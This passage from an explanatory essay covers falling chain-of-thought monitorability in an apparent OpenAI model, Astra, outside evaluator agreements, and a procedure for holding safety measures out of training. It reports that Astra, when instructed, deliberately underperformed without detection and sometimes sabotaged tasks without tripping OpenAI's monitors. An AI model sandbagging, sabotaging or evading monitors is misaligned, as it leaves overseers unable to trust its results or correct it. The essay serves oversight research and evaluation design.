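A held-out measure can weaken without anyone deliberately training on it, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. On September 3, its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write incriminating things there. Astra's system card calls the fall in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI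 admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and could sometimes sabotage a task without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and suggests that evasion may occur mostly in tasks that need little reasoning. Its evidence comes mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade, so it doesn't show that Astra evades without being instructed to. But the shopkeeper's question also needs little reasoning, and the loss would matter there.

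Part of the cause may be the model's design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a network pass information through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so some of the reasoning never appears as text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the first report of this design had caused undue alarm, and said that the company had limited its use. Pachocki has also warned against a race toward models that nobody can monitor, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). He coauthored Korbak's 2025 paper, which asked developers to report monitorability. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers now has them file that report with the EU's AI Office.

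The loss of monitorability also affects how we should interpret Astra's other results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. If the monitor had caught 80 percent of Sol's misbehavior and only 40 percent of Astra's, Astra would have received half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI also reports better results on other alignment tests, so the improvement is probably at least partly real. A check that didn't rely on the chain of thought would help show how much of the improvement is real. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

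OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that each model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. This is sensible, but the monitorability score now affects which models advance. If teams adjust their training recipes after a poor score, the score will itself come under selection pressure.

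OpenAI has also agreed to give outside evaluators access. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it signed agreements on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards, whether strong tests can elicit subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will see selected training data and records of training interventions, which should help it judge whether a measure was in fact kept out of training. Test scores alone can't show this. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable.

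Anthropic pledged in September to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements fall short of that promise, though he approves of the evaluators. Anthropic's policy is to avoid training on the chain of thought, but its accidental exposures show that someone needs to check whether the policy is followed. An evaluator with employee-level access could inspect what the graders receive.

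### A procedure for holding measures out

A developer could combine these ideas into a five-step procedure. No company has published an experiment showing that the whole procedure works, and the details below are suggestions.

1. **List the measures.** The list should include every score that influences a model, including scores that filter data, choose between checkpoints or guide human raters. For each measure, the developer records what it reads, which examples it was fitted to and who built it. If a new model learns from the outputs of an older one, the older model's measures belong on the list too.

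2. **Assign each measure to training or to the reserve.** The developer should group measures by how their errors overlap, using experiments where possible, and keep closely related measures on the same side. The shop assistant's developer might train on pairs of plain and loaded questions and on one frozen probe for false claims. The reserve could then hold the chain of thought, realistic sales tasks and a set of labeled examples for fitting a different probe later. If an error exposes the chain of thought to a grader, every CoT monitor moves to the training side for that model and for later models that learn from it.

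3. **Log every use.** An entry might say that version 14 passed 71 of 100 sales tasks and that the team then removed a batch of role-play data. The decision matters as much as the score, because it shows whether the measure has started to steer training. The log should include discarded models and use storage that nobody can edit, as OpenAI recommends for agents' transcripts.

4. **Restrict access.** People who design the training should not see the held-out prompts, and for most purposes they need only a pass or a fail. This conflicts with openness. OpenAI has released data and code from its monitorability tests so that other companies can report comparable results, though some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. Anyone can train on a public test, deliberately or because a copy ends up in their data. A developer can use a public version for comparison with other companies and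 keep a private one, with different situations, in reserve.

5. **Retire a measure once it has guided too many decisions.** The developer should set the limit before the first use. By Dwork and colleagues' counting argument, if a test has a 1 percent chance of badly misjudging any model chosen in advance, that chance could reach 8 percent after three pass-or-fail results, and after ten the argument gives no guarantee at all. A retired measure can move to the training side, but the developer needs a replacement with different errors first.

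A held-out test is hardest to keep out of training when a promising model fails it. If the team adjusts the model until it passes, the test has become a training target, even if it is still listed as held out. It is safer to return to an earlier checkpoint, look for the cause in the training data or the graders, and judge the new model with a held-out measure that the team has not yet used. A developer with only one held-out measure can't do this, and would have to either discard the model or release it without an independent check.
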